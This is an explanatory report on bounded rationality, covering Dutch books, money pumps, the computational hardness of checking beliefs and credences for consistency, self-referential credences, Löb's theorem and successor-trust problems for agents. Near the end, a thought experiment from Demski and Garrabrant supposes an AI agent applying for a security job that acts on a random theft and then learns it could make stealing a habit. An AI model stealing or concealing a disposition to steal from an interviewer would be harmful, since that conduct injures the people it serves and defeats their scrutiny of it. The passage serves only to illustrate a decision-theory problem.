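# Bounded rationality and the limits of consistency in agents that act in the world

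## What consistency means for an agent with limited resources

Bounded rationality is reasoning and choice under limits of time, memory and computing power. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study it because every agent has such limits, whether it is a person choosing a pension or a program steering a robot. The older theory of rational choice describes an agent without these limits. Its main standard is consistency, which means that the agent's beliefs and choices all fit together and that rewording a question never changes the agent's answer. A limited agent cannot fully meet this standard. After seventy years, researchers still disagree about how much this matters and what the agent should do about it.

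### Beliefs that fit together

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks it will probably rain. Credences are coherent when they obey the three axioms of probability. First, no credence is below 0. Second, a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1. Third, when two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. To be coherent, an agent's credences in rain and in no rain must therefore add up to 1.

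Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, which add up to more than 1. A bookmaker sells it two tickets. One costs $0.70 and pays $1 if it rains, and the other costs $0.50 and pays $1 if it stays dry. Each price is fair by the agent's own credences, since a 0.7 chance of a dollar is worth 70 cents and a 0.5 chance is worth 50.

| Weather | Ticket on rain | Ticket on no rain | Net result |
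|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$0.30 | −$0.50 | −$0.20 |
| No rain | −$0.70 | +$0.50 | −$0.20 |

The agent has paid $1.20 for two tickets that together return exactly $1. If its credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the agent for $0.90 and collected the dollar.

A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. A bookmaker can construct one against any agent whose betting odds violate the axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955, showing that, given some restrictions on the bets, nobody can construct a Dutch book against an agent whose odds obey the axioms. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called credences "incoherent" if they are open to a Dutch book and "coherent" if they are not.

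The loss is sure only if somebody offers the bets and the agent takes them, and an agent can decline to gamble. If a bookmaker took the wrong side of both tickets, the agent would be sure to gain 20 cents. The example shows that two credences do not fit together, but it takes further argument to show that the agent has a duty to be coherent.

### Preferences that fit together

Preferences are transitive when an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an academic whose preferences are not transitive. She can be a full professor at $5,000 a year (contract A), an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title outweighs a small difference in pay. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. She starts with A, and the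 dean charges her $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. These trades are a money pump, because they leave her with the contract she began with and $60 poorer, and the dean can then repeat them.

If she knows that exactly three offers are coming, she can avoid this by reasoning backwards from the last. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second means ending up with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C, having paid once for something she wanted. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let her keep A for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers B. If she refuses that too, he offers C, and if she turns down everything, she keeps A for free. She would take C over A at the end, so she would take B over C at the second offer, and her first decision is therefore between B and A minus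 the fee. She prefers A to B by enough to cover the fee, so her foresight leads her to pay for a contract she already had.

Transitivity is one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities: V = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is its utility. For an agent that values every euro equally, a bet with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20 is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if it were maximising such an average. The other axioms are completeness (the agent can compare any two options), continuity (roughly,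 no option is infinitely better than another) and independence (a preference between two gambles does not change when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third gamble).

Choices are coherent when they obey these axioms, but the axioms are not all equally plausible as requirements of rationality. A person who cannot rank two careers violates completeness without contradicting herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* treats completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality.

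### Where inconsistency can appear

The rain bettor's beliefs conflict with each other, and so do the academic's preferences. Each holds the conflicting attitudes at the same time, which the axioms rule out.

Inconsistency over time is harder to define. Someone who preferred tea in May and coffee in June has changed her mind, which no axiom forbids. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the experimental evidence that people have intransitive preferences does not distinguish such changes from preferences that are inconsistent at a single time. Reversals over time can even be useful. The food available to a foraging animal now may indicate what will be available in a minute, so the choices that bring in the most food need not be transitive. The worrying case is the narrower one in which an agent abandons a plan without having learned anything since making it.

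An agent can also answer the same question differently when it is framed differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these respondents, 72 percent chose the certain option. When other respondents read the same programmes described by the number of people who would die, 78 percent chose the gamble. If the two groups were alike, at least half of all respondents would have changed their choice with the wording (72 + 78 − 100). A later meta-analysis confirmed that framing drives most of the variation in such experiments, but no combination of the predictors in the leading formal theories of risky choice could account for the effect.

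Finally, an agent can give different answers when asked the same question more than once. Language models do this routinely because they usually choose their words partly at random. For example, an agent asked three times for its credences in rain and no rain might answer 0.8 and 0.4, then 0.6 and 0.2, then 0.7 and 0.3. The first two pairs are incoherent because they don't add up to 1, but the averages, 0.7 and 0.3, do. This inconsistency is due to noise, which is variation in an agent's answers to the same question across samples or wordings. If the averages had been 0.7 and 0.5, the agent would have a persistent inconsistency, which more sampling would not remove. An experiment that asks each question only once will have difficulty distinguishing noise from persistent inconsistency.

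### Consistent, accurate, calibrated

Coherence concerns only how an agent's attitudes relate to one another. A desert forecaster who announces a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.1 chance of no rain every morning is coherent, even though the forecast is wrong nearly every day.

An incoherent agent can be more accurate, meaning closer to the truth, than a coherent one. Suppose one agent has credences of 0.95 in rain and 0.10 in no rain, another has 0.3 and 0.7, and it rains. The first agent's credences add up to 1.05, so a bookmaker could in principle take five cents from it on one-dollar bets. But its credences were closer to the truth than the second agent's, and it had an umbrella when the rain came.

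An agent is calibrated if about 70 percent of the statements to which it gives a credence of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other credence. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day is calibrated and coherent, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take a coat today. High accuracy can be just as unhelpful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fewer than 3 percent of card payments are fraudulent, so a fraud detector that passes every payment is right more than 97 percent of the time but catches no fraud. Anyone scoring an agent's judgements therefore has to decide first what the judgements are for.

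Researchers who disagree sharply about human rationality agree that consistency alone does not make beliefs adequate. Tversky and Kahneman, whose work did most to publicise human inconsistency, wrote that for judged probabilities to be adequate, "internal consistency is not enough". Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who doubt that consistency of belief matters much for high-stakes decisions, use this passage as their epigraph. Researchers still disagree about whether consistency is even necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meeting a standard of coherence may even get in the way of meeting a standard of accuracy.

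### What the bounds are

The modern study of limited agents goes back to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the American economist Herbert Simon. Simon noted that the "global" rationality of economic theory requires a chooser to foresee every possible outcome of every option, know the probabilities, attach a definite value to each outcome, and rank them all on one scale. He saw no evidence that people do or could do anything like this when a choice is at all complex. He proposed basing the theory of choice instead on the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have.

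Simon proposed instead a chooser that looks for something good enough. A person selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. This threshold, called an aspiration level, rises when acceptable offers come easily and falls when they do not. Simon later named the strategy satisficing. To estimate how much work it might save, he tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he searched only for clearly winning positions. He acknowledged that two positions and one player give only a rough estimate, but the difference is so large that the imprecision hardly matters.

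A seller who follows this strategy gives up some consistency. The seller can refuse $15,500 in a busy spring and accept $14,500 in a slow autumn, and an observer who saw only those two decisions would call them a reversal.

Simon argued that adding the cost of search to the sum and maximising as before would not rescue the old theory, because the organism does not generally know those costs either. He also separated two easily confused questions, how an agent should act given its limits and how somebody could relax those limits. He used the term "limited" rationality in 1955 and "bounded rationality" in 1957.

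Human cognitive limits are fairly well measured. Short-term memory holds about seven items, or perhaps only four, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Resource Bounded Agents*, and attention and processing speed are also limited. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak called this general condition the "finitary predicament". For any agent, human or artificial, the limits that matter are time, memory, computing power and the number of samples, meaning the cases it can observe, recall or simulate before it has to decide.

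### Logical omniscience and hard problems

No bounded agent can satisfy the ideal theory's assumption of logical omniscience, which is that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The assumption enters through the axiom on tautologies when that axiom is extended to all logical and mathematical truths. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard example in 1967, in which a person is asked to bet on a remote digit of π. Mathematics fixes the digit, so her only coherent credence that it is a 7 is 1 or 0, and she must compute the digit to find out which. Savage thought this "really wasteful" if the computing cost more than the prize. If she has not computed the digit, the sensible credence is 0.1. Under the theory, that credence exposes her to a sure loss, but nobody can identify the loss until someone computes the digit.

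Savage asked whether the theory could account for the time and effort of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. One of several repairs, which Peter Walley described in 1991, counts an event as possible until the agent has worked out that it conflicts with what she knows. If she has yet to compute a digit, all ten values remain possible until she does. The drawback is that her credences can then change through thought alone, without new evidence.

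How much thought full consistency would take is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how fast the work grows with their size. One such problem is deciding whether statements built from simple claims with "and", "or" and "not" can all be true together. Each added claim doubles the number of combinations of true and false, so twenty claims allow about a million combinations and forty allow about a trillion. But it is quick to check whether a given combination makes every statement true.

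Checking a large set of beliefs for consistency is, in general, NP-hard. P is the class of yes-or-no problems, called tractable, that a computer can solve in time that grows at most as a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. If the time grows as the square of the length, for instance, doubling the length quadruples the work. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a tractable method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists, though this is unproven. NP-hardness describes the worst cases as problems grow, so many particular instances are still easy.

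### Four views of what a limited agent should do

In this report, a decision is wise if it serves the agent's own aims as well as possible given the agent's information and the amount of thinking it can do. Consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for making wise decisions in this sense. There are four competing views on how the two are related, and they differ partly on facts, such as whether an agent's inconsistencies follow a pattern and whether greater ability removes them.

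On the most traditional view, full consistency remains the ideal, and a limited agent should come as close to it as it can. A second view, with roots in computer science, is that the agent's whole program should be judged by the results it achieves with the hardware and deadlines it has, and that the best such program may be inconsistent. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig take a more relaxed position in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), arguing that inconsistency often does little harm and that an agent does better to use simple rules that suit its surroundings. On the fourth view, which comes from engineering, designers should expect inconsistencies, find out where they occur, and build procedures around the agent that catch them or cancel them out.

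## Why a limited agent cannot check all its beliefs

*Probabilistic Satisfiability*, by Finger and De Bona, uses a puzzle to introduce the problem of testing credences. Three friends drink at the same bar, and every night at least two of them are there. Each says he goes on only 60 percent of nights. No two friends are ever away on the same night, so their absences are mutually exclusive, and anyone who believes all three men has a credence of 0.4 in each absence. Any two of these credences add up to 0.8, which is allowable, but all three add up to 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so at least one friend is wrong about his habits.

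An agent that compares its beliefs two at a time can miss conflicts that involve more than two, and checking larger groups can miss conflicts too. If an agent has a credence of 0.1 in each of eleven mutually exclusive events, any ten of the credences add up to 1, and the conflict appears only when the agent adds the eleventh. Plain beliefs can conflict in the same way. Someone might believe that Ann is older than Bob, that Bob is older than Carol, and so on through a hundred people, and also that the last person is older than Ann. Any ninety-nine of these hundred beliefs are consistent. To be sure of finding every conflict, an agent has to test the whole set at once.

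### Counting the combinations

The most direct way to test a whole set of beliefs for consistency is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the simple claims that make up the beliefs. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes all of them true. If the simple claims are logically independent, so that the truth of some never settles the truth of others, a table for n claims has 2ⁿ lines.

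Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how many lines of a truth table an ideal computer could check. His machine checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10²³ lines per second. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. The table for 138 claims has more than 3 × 10⁴¹. Today's estimate of the universe's age is nearer 14 billion years, but this lowers the limit by only one claim, because each added claim doubles the number of lines. For the same reason, a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more claims.

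The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this argument, from Cherniak's book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), in which a person with 140 independent beliefs has about 1.4 × 10⁴² "pairs of beliefs" to check. That number is mistaken, because it is the number of lines in the truth table, 2¹⁴⁰. There are only 9,730 pairs, which a person could check in about a month of working days at one a minute. The mistake matters because checking every pair is feasible but, as the example of the three friends shows, doesn't establish that the beliefs are consistent together.

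A human mind holds far more than 138 claims. Cherniak supposed that a person forms one memory per waking minute and forgets nine tenths of them, which leaves over two million after seventy years. Adding vocabulary, general knowledge, goals and skills brought his total to about three million items. He offered this as a crude estimate, and not every item is a belief. But even if the total were a thousand times too high, the truth table would still be too large to complete.

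Truth tables also cover only the simplest logic, in which "and", "or" and "not" join whole statements. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can decide, for every argument that uses "all" and "some", whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The perfect logician of traditional theories of rationality would therefore need abilities that no algorithm has. Cherniak found no earlier discussion of this point.

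### Why nobody expects a shortcut

Cherniak's calculation is for the truth table, a slow method, so it doesn't rule out a faster one. Computer scientists call testing statements for consistency the satisfiability problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, every known method must search a number of cases that grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem.

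In 1971, Stephen Cook gave a strong reason to doubt that anyone will find a fast test of consistency. He studied satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, and proved that it is NP-complete. This means that it is in NP, the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, and that every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. The translation describes a run of the checking program in simple statements, such as "memory cell 5 holds a 1 at step 12". Further statements require each step to follow from the one before and the last step to accept the proof. All these statements can be true together exactly when an acceptable proof exists. A fast test of consistency would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, including thousands for which people have looked for one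 without success.

### Testing credences

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) studied the corresponding test for credences in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*. Call each line of the truth table a possible world. An agent with credences p₁, …, pₘ in m statements is coherent if every world can be given a non-negative weight such that the weights add up to 1 and the worlds in which statement i is true have a total weight of pᵢ. In the bar puzzle only four worlds are possible, one with everybody present and three with one friend away. Each of the three needs a weight of 0.4, which leaves −0.2 for the world with everybody present. Since weights cannot be negative, the credences are incoherent.

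With n claims there are 2ⁿ weights to find, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues used a standard result about linear equations to show that if any weights work for m credences, some set works in which at most m + 1 worlds have a weight above zero. For 300 credences, a list of at most 301 worlds and their weights is enough, and a computer can check it quickly. The problem is therefore in NP. It is also NP-hard, because ordinary satisfiability is the special case in which every credence is 1.

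Credences can be harder to test than plain beliefs. When no statement involves more than two simple claims, testing plain beliefs is tractable, but testing credences is still NP-complete. The proof uses a colouring puzzle, which is easier to picture as an exam timetable. A college has to schedule its exams on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday so that no student has two on the same day. An agent is certain that no exam takes place on two days, and that exams with a student in common fall on different days. For each exam, it assigns a credence of 1/3 to each of the three days.

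The three credences for each exam add up to 1, so every world with any weight gives each exam exactly one day and is a valid timetable. Conversely, any valid timetable yields two more by moving every exam forward one or two days, with Wednesday followed by Monday, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three timetables reproduces all the credences. The agent is therefore coherent if and only if the college can make a timetable, and deciding whether it can is NP-complete. The credences of 1/3 require each exam to take place on at least one of the three days, which plain beliefs about two claims at a time cannot express. In *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988) also found that testing statements in a formal logic of probability for consistency is NP-complete.

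A bookmaker looking for a Dutch book faces the same difficulty. A Dutch book exists exactly when the agent's credences are incoherent, so anyone who could always tell quickly whether one exists could also test coherence quickly. If an inconsistency is too hard for the agent to find, an opponent of similar ability may be unable to exploit it, unless the opponent planted it.

### Getting credences from a model

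An agent could try to avoid the test by taking all its credences from a single model that is coherent by construction. The usual choice is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from some variables to others and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. These tables fix a coherent credence in every statement about the variables, but those credences are difficult to work out.

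Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A set of statements can be turned into a network by making each simple claim an independent variable with a 50% chance of being true, then adding variables that compute "and", "or" and "not". A final variable is true exactly when all the statements are true. The probability that it is true equals the share of possible truth assignments that make every statement true, so it is above zero exactly when the statements are consistent. An agent that could always compute this probability quickly could also quickly solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether such a set of statements is consistent.

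Even approximating credences is NP-hard, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. Suppose an agent could estimate the probability of any claim, given some evidence, with an error always below 0.5. It could take as evidence that all the statements are true, and estimate the probability of the first simple claim. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so if the statements have any solution, they have one in which that claim is true. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so if there is any solution, there is one in which the claim is false. The agent fixes the claim accordingly, adds it to the evidence and goes on to the next. After one pass, it has a complete combination that makes all the statements true if any combination does, and checking it is easy. The agent could therefore solve satisfiability even with such rough estimates, as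 long as the error bound was guaranteed.

Sampling fails here because cases that match the evidence can be too rare to find. An agent can repeatedly toss a fair coin for each of forty claims and keep the combinations that match its evidence, but if only one combination matches, it will turn up about once in a trillion attempts.

### From credences to choices

In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) extend the objection to Savage's theory of choice. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences obey his axioms chooses as if it had coherent credences and maximised expected utility. The first axiom requires the agent to rank every option. Ten goods can make 1,024 baskets, which form 523,776 pairs of baskets, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 different items.

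Counting comparisons somewhat overstates the problem. A shopper who gives each item a value and adds the values up can compare any two baskets without having stored a ranking. But finding the best basket within a budget is then the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. (Which preferences keep such choices tractable is the subject of theorems by the economist Modibo Camara.)

Defenders of Savage answer that his theory describes only choices, and that an agent can choose as if it maximised expected utility without doing the calculation. Bossaerts and colleagues call this a false defence. They argue that if an agent's choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem, the agent has somehow solved that problem, whatever process it used. The argument is sound for agents that match the theory on problems of every size, but it does not rule out a shopper who matches it when choosing among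 an apple, an orange and a banana.

Choice can be intractable even with only two options. In the preprint *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers an agent that knows how a signal is produced but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. An investor, for example, may understand how a firm's accounts, managers and auditors produce its final report but still have to work out what a particular report implies. Liu keeps the states, actions and utilities fixed and varies only the process that produces the signal. If one action is best in every state, the agent can ignore the signal. Otherwise, under a standard assumption, no tractable method finds the best action for every process and signal. The proof builds a process whose signal makes one action best if most assignments of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfy the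 formula, and another action best if they do not.

Settling for nearly the best payoff does not help an agent that must guarantee that payoff after every signal. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 10 in rain and 6 in dry weather, while leaving it at home is worth 2 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Someone who always takes the umbrella gets at least 60 percent of the best possible payoff without looking at a forecast. Liu's second theorem shows that if P differs from NP, no tractable deterministic method can guarantee 61 percent after every signal from every process. This is true even for processes with only two possible signals.

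Liu finds only one tractable case, in which the agent may do badly on rare signals and the number of possible signals has a known polynomial limit. The agent can simulate the process many times, record which states produced each signal and choose the action that would have done best. Simulation suits this case because the uncertainty comes from a random process. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that sampling is often a poor way to reduce uncertainty about a hard calculation. For instance, packing a knapsack at random many times is a bad way to find the best packing.

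### What the hardness results leave open

All these results except Church's theorem depend on unproven assumptions, usually that P differs from NP. Liu's theorem on exact choice needs only a weaker assumption, which could hold even if P equals NP.

More importantly, the results concern worst cases. Cherniak chose 138 claims as too many to check with a truth table. Within about three years, Finger and De Bona report, researchers had programs that solved coherence problems with 140 variables and 300 statements. These programs used linear programming, typically keeping a short list of worlds and repeatedly replacing one with another that fitted the credences better, so they never had to list all 2¹⁴⁰ worlds. Cherniak's calculation shows that brute force fails, but other methods can solve many problems of the same size.

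The hard cases also tend to occur within a narrow range of ratios of statements to simple claims. In one well-studied version of satisfiability, each statement has three parts joined by "or", and experimenters generate the statements at random. Nearly every set is consistent when there are fewer than three statements per claim and inconsistent when there are more than six, and a program soon finds a solution in the first case and a conflict in the second. The slow cases cluster around 4.3 statements per claim, where about half the sets are consistent. Finger and De Bona found a similar peak in difficulty for credences at a ratio of about 4, although they tested only small problems, with 40 variables and four probabilities each. Real beliefs are not generated at random, so it is unclear how often people or machines face problems near the peak.

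Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that testing the credences is tractable when each statement involves at most two claims and the links between claims form a tree, with no closed loops. Two claims are linked if they appear in the same statement. The three friends form the smallest possible loop, since each pair of them appears in a statement. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is also fast when the network has no loops.

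In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij drew on this kind of result to reply to cognitive scientists who had suggested that the mind copes with Bayesian inference by approximating it. They argued that approximation alone does not make inference tractable, because the approximate problem is generally intractable too. Anyone explaining how the mind manages must also identify the restricted class of problems it deals with and show that the method is fast on that class.

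Human beliefs may have some helpful structure of this kind, because people keep many of them in separate compartments. If 140 claims fall into fourteen groups of ten, and the agent checks only within groups, the truth tables have 14,336 lines in total, which a computer can check in an instant. Cherniak argued that compartments also keep errors from spreading. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a single contradiction would lead an agent that drew all the consequences of its beliefs to believe everything. People draw few consequences and seldom carry them from one compartment to another, so a contradiction does limited damage. But a conflict between two compartments can go unnoticed for years, until a decision depends on both.

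## Limits that arise when an agent reasons about itself

With enough computing power, an agent could complete any truth table and test any finite set of credences, but other limits would remain because the agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of someone who has to map an unfinished road, when the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. The mapmaker cannot produce a correct map, however long they think about it.

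An agent that knows its own choice in advance can face a contradiction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an artificial agent with two options. Option A pays 50 cents. Option B pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent knows every logical truth, including what its own program will do, and always takes the option that pays more. If it is going to choose A, then B is worth $1 and it should choose B. If it is going to choose B, then B is worth nothing and it should choose A. No agent, however powerful, can fit this description. An agent that knows less about itself avoids the contradiction, and the paper's bounded inductive agents learn to take the 50 cents when the offer is repeated.

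### A statement about the agent's own credence

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), the philosopher Michael Caie used self-reference to argue that a rational agent's credences need not always be coherent. Let S be a statement that is true exactly when the agent's credence in S is below 0.5. The score for the agent's credences in S and not-S is the sum of their squared distances from the truth values of those statements, where true is 1 and false is 0. A lower score is better.

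| Credence in S | Credence in not-S | Coherent? | Is S true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | No | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

If the credence in S is x, a coherent pair has an error of 2x² when x is at least 0.5 and 2(1 − x)² when x is below 0.5. The lowest error a coherent pair can have is therefore 0.5. The incoherent pair in the last row has an error of 0.25.

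This result conflicts with a standard argument for coherence. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate, whatever the facts are. This guarantee holds only when changing the credences doesn't change the facts. The nearest coherent pair to 0.5 and 1 is 0.25 and 0.75. If S stayed false, the move would reduce the error from 0.25 to 0.125, and if S stayed true, from 1.25 to 1.125. But lowering the credence in S to 0.25 turns S from false to true, so the error rises from 0.25 to 1.125.

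Coherence also doesn't protect the agent from losing money to a bookmaker who can read its credences. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in S will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, but at that credence S is false, so the agent loses 50 cents. An agent with a credence of 0.4 will sell the ticket for 40 cents, but at that credence S is true, so the agent owes $1 and loses 60 cents. The agent loses at least 50 cents whatever its credence.

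One objection to Caie's argument is that nobody should choose a credence for its effects. Suppose someone offers to tell you the answers to a hundred questions if you first become certain that Paris is in Spain. Accepting would make your beliefs more accurate overall, but the certainty would still be unreasonable, because all the evidence is against it. The incoherent agent does something similar. It can see that a statement is false, but it keeps its credence at 0.5 because a lower credence would make the statement true.

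The objection is a good one, but it doesn't lead to a better credence. If the agent follows the evidence, then at 0.5 it sees that S is false and lowers its credence. Below 0.5, S is true, so the agent has reason to raise its credence again.

This loop depends on the agent knowing its own credences exactly. Schechter notes in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* that a related paradox of Caie's requires a thinker who can perfectly tell credences above 0.5 from credences below it. Real agents can't do this. An agent that can't tell 0.499 from 0.5 can hold a credence of about 0.5 in S without being able to work out whether S is true.

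Schechter also constructs a paradox that does not depend on such fine discrimination. It uses the principle that nobody should give any credence to a claim of the form "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". Let L be the statement "the rational credence in L is 0". By the principle, the rational credence in "L is true, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0. The two halves of that claim are equivalent, so the whole claim is equivalent to L, and the rational credence in L is also 0. This is what L states, so the reasoning proves L. But the rational credence in a proven statement cannot be 0.

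Schechter considers several ways to avoid the problem, each with a drawback. One is to give up the principle, although it is about as weak as a principle linking credences to beliefs about rational credences can be. Another is to accept that some apparently meaningful statements have no rational credence. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* develops a theory in which some self-referring sentences receive a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

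### Trusting one's own proofs

An agent that relied on proof instead of credences would face a different difficulty, which follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems with enough arithmetic to express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

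□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then P is true". Suppose the sentence is provable. The system can then also prove that the sentence is provable, by checking the proof, and together these prove P. So if the sentence is provable, P is provable. Now assume the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". The system can then prove that if the sentence is provable, P is true. This is the sentence itself, so the system has proved it, and P follows.

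A system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If it could prove this for every P, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that Löb's theorem creates a problem for an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and the successor will have the same goal, proof system and rule. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, because the successor is meant to handle situations the agent hasn't worked through. It needs a general argument that the successor will act only when it has proved that the action serves the goal, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that all its actions will therefore serve the goal. To show that whatever the successor proves is true, the agent must prove "if P is provable,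 then P is true" for every claim P that some action serves the goal. By Löb's theorem, it can do that only if it can already prove every one of those claims, including those about actions that would defeat the goal.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" agents produce further agents like themselves, as identical tiles cover a floor. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

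Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor and remaining the same agent over time, so the obstacle also applies to an agent that relies on its future self. Trusting the future self without reason creates another problem, the procrastination paradox. An agent whose goal is to press a button at some point can decide every morning that it will do so later, and never press it. So far, the formal results that avoid both problems cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable threshold, like Simon's house seller.

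### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to choose badly even when it knows everything relevant to the choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and that it will receive whichever bill it takes.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and the $10 if the search ends without one. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems obvious that no such proof exists.

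To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.
2. It receives $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In classical logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
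4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can reproduce this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem P is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's beliefs are all true and consistent with one another. Its mistake is to treat a logical "if" as a prediction of what would happen if it acted differently. Perfect consistency does not prevent this mistake, because the statement about the $10 is true only as a result of the agent's bad choice.

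Changing how the agent searches for proofs helps only in simple cases. If it looks for the shortest proofs first and acts on whatever it learns about both bills, it will take the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that when the world is harder to predict, the straightforward proof gets longer, while the misleading one stays about the same length because it bypasses the details of the world.

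It is also not enough for the agent to be slightly unsure what it will do. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers turning right, it imagines being damaged, expects a disaster and turns left. Its estimate for turning right is well defined, but it reflects the damage to its circuits rather than the conditions on the road.

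An agent can learn more realistic estimates of its actions' results by sometimes acting at random, in a way it can't itself predict. But a random act can have different results from a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. A single random theft might go unpunished as a freak event, while a regular disposition to steal would keep the agent from getting the job. If the random theft did go unpunished, the agent would wrongly learn that it could make a habit of stealing and still get the job.

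The problem is that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how an agent inside the world should work out the results of actions it will not take. Demski and Garrabrant don't present it as a forecast that intelligent machines will pick up the wrong bill. People easily take the $10, even when they know in advance that they will.

### Two partial escapes

The logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, a term that applies to all and only its true sentences. With such a term, the language could express "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a language can contain its own probability function. The result came out of a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which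 described it in a notice, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

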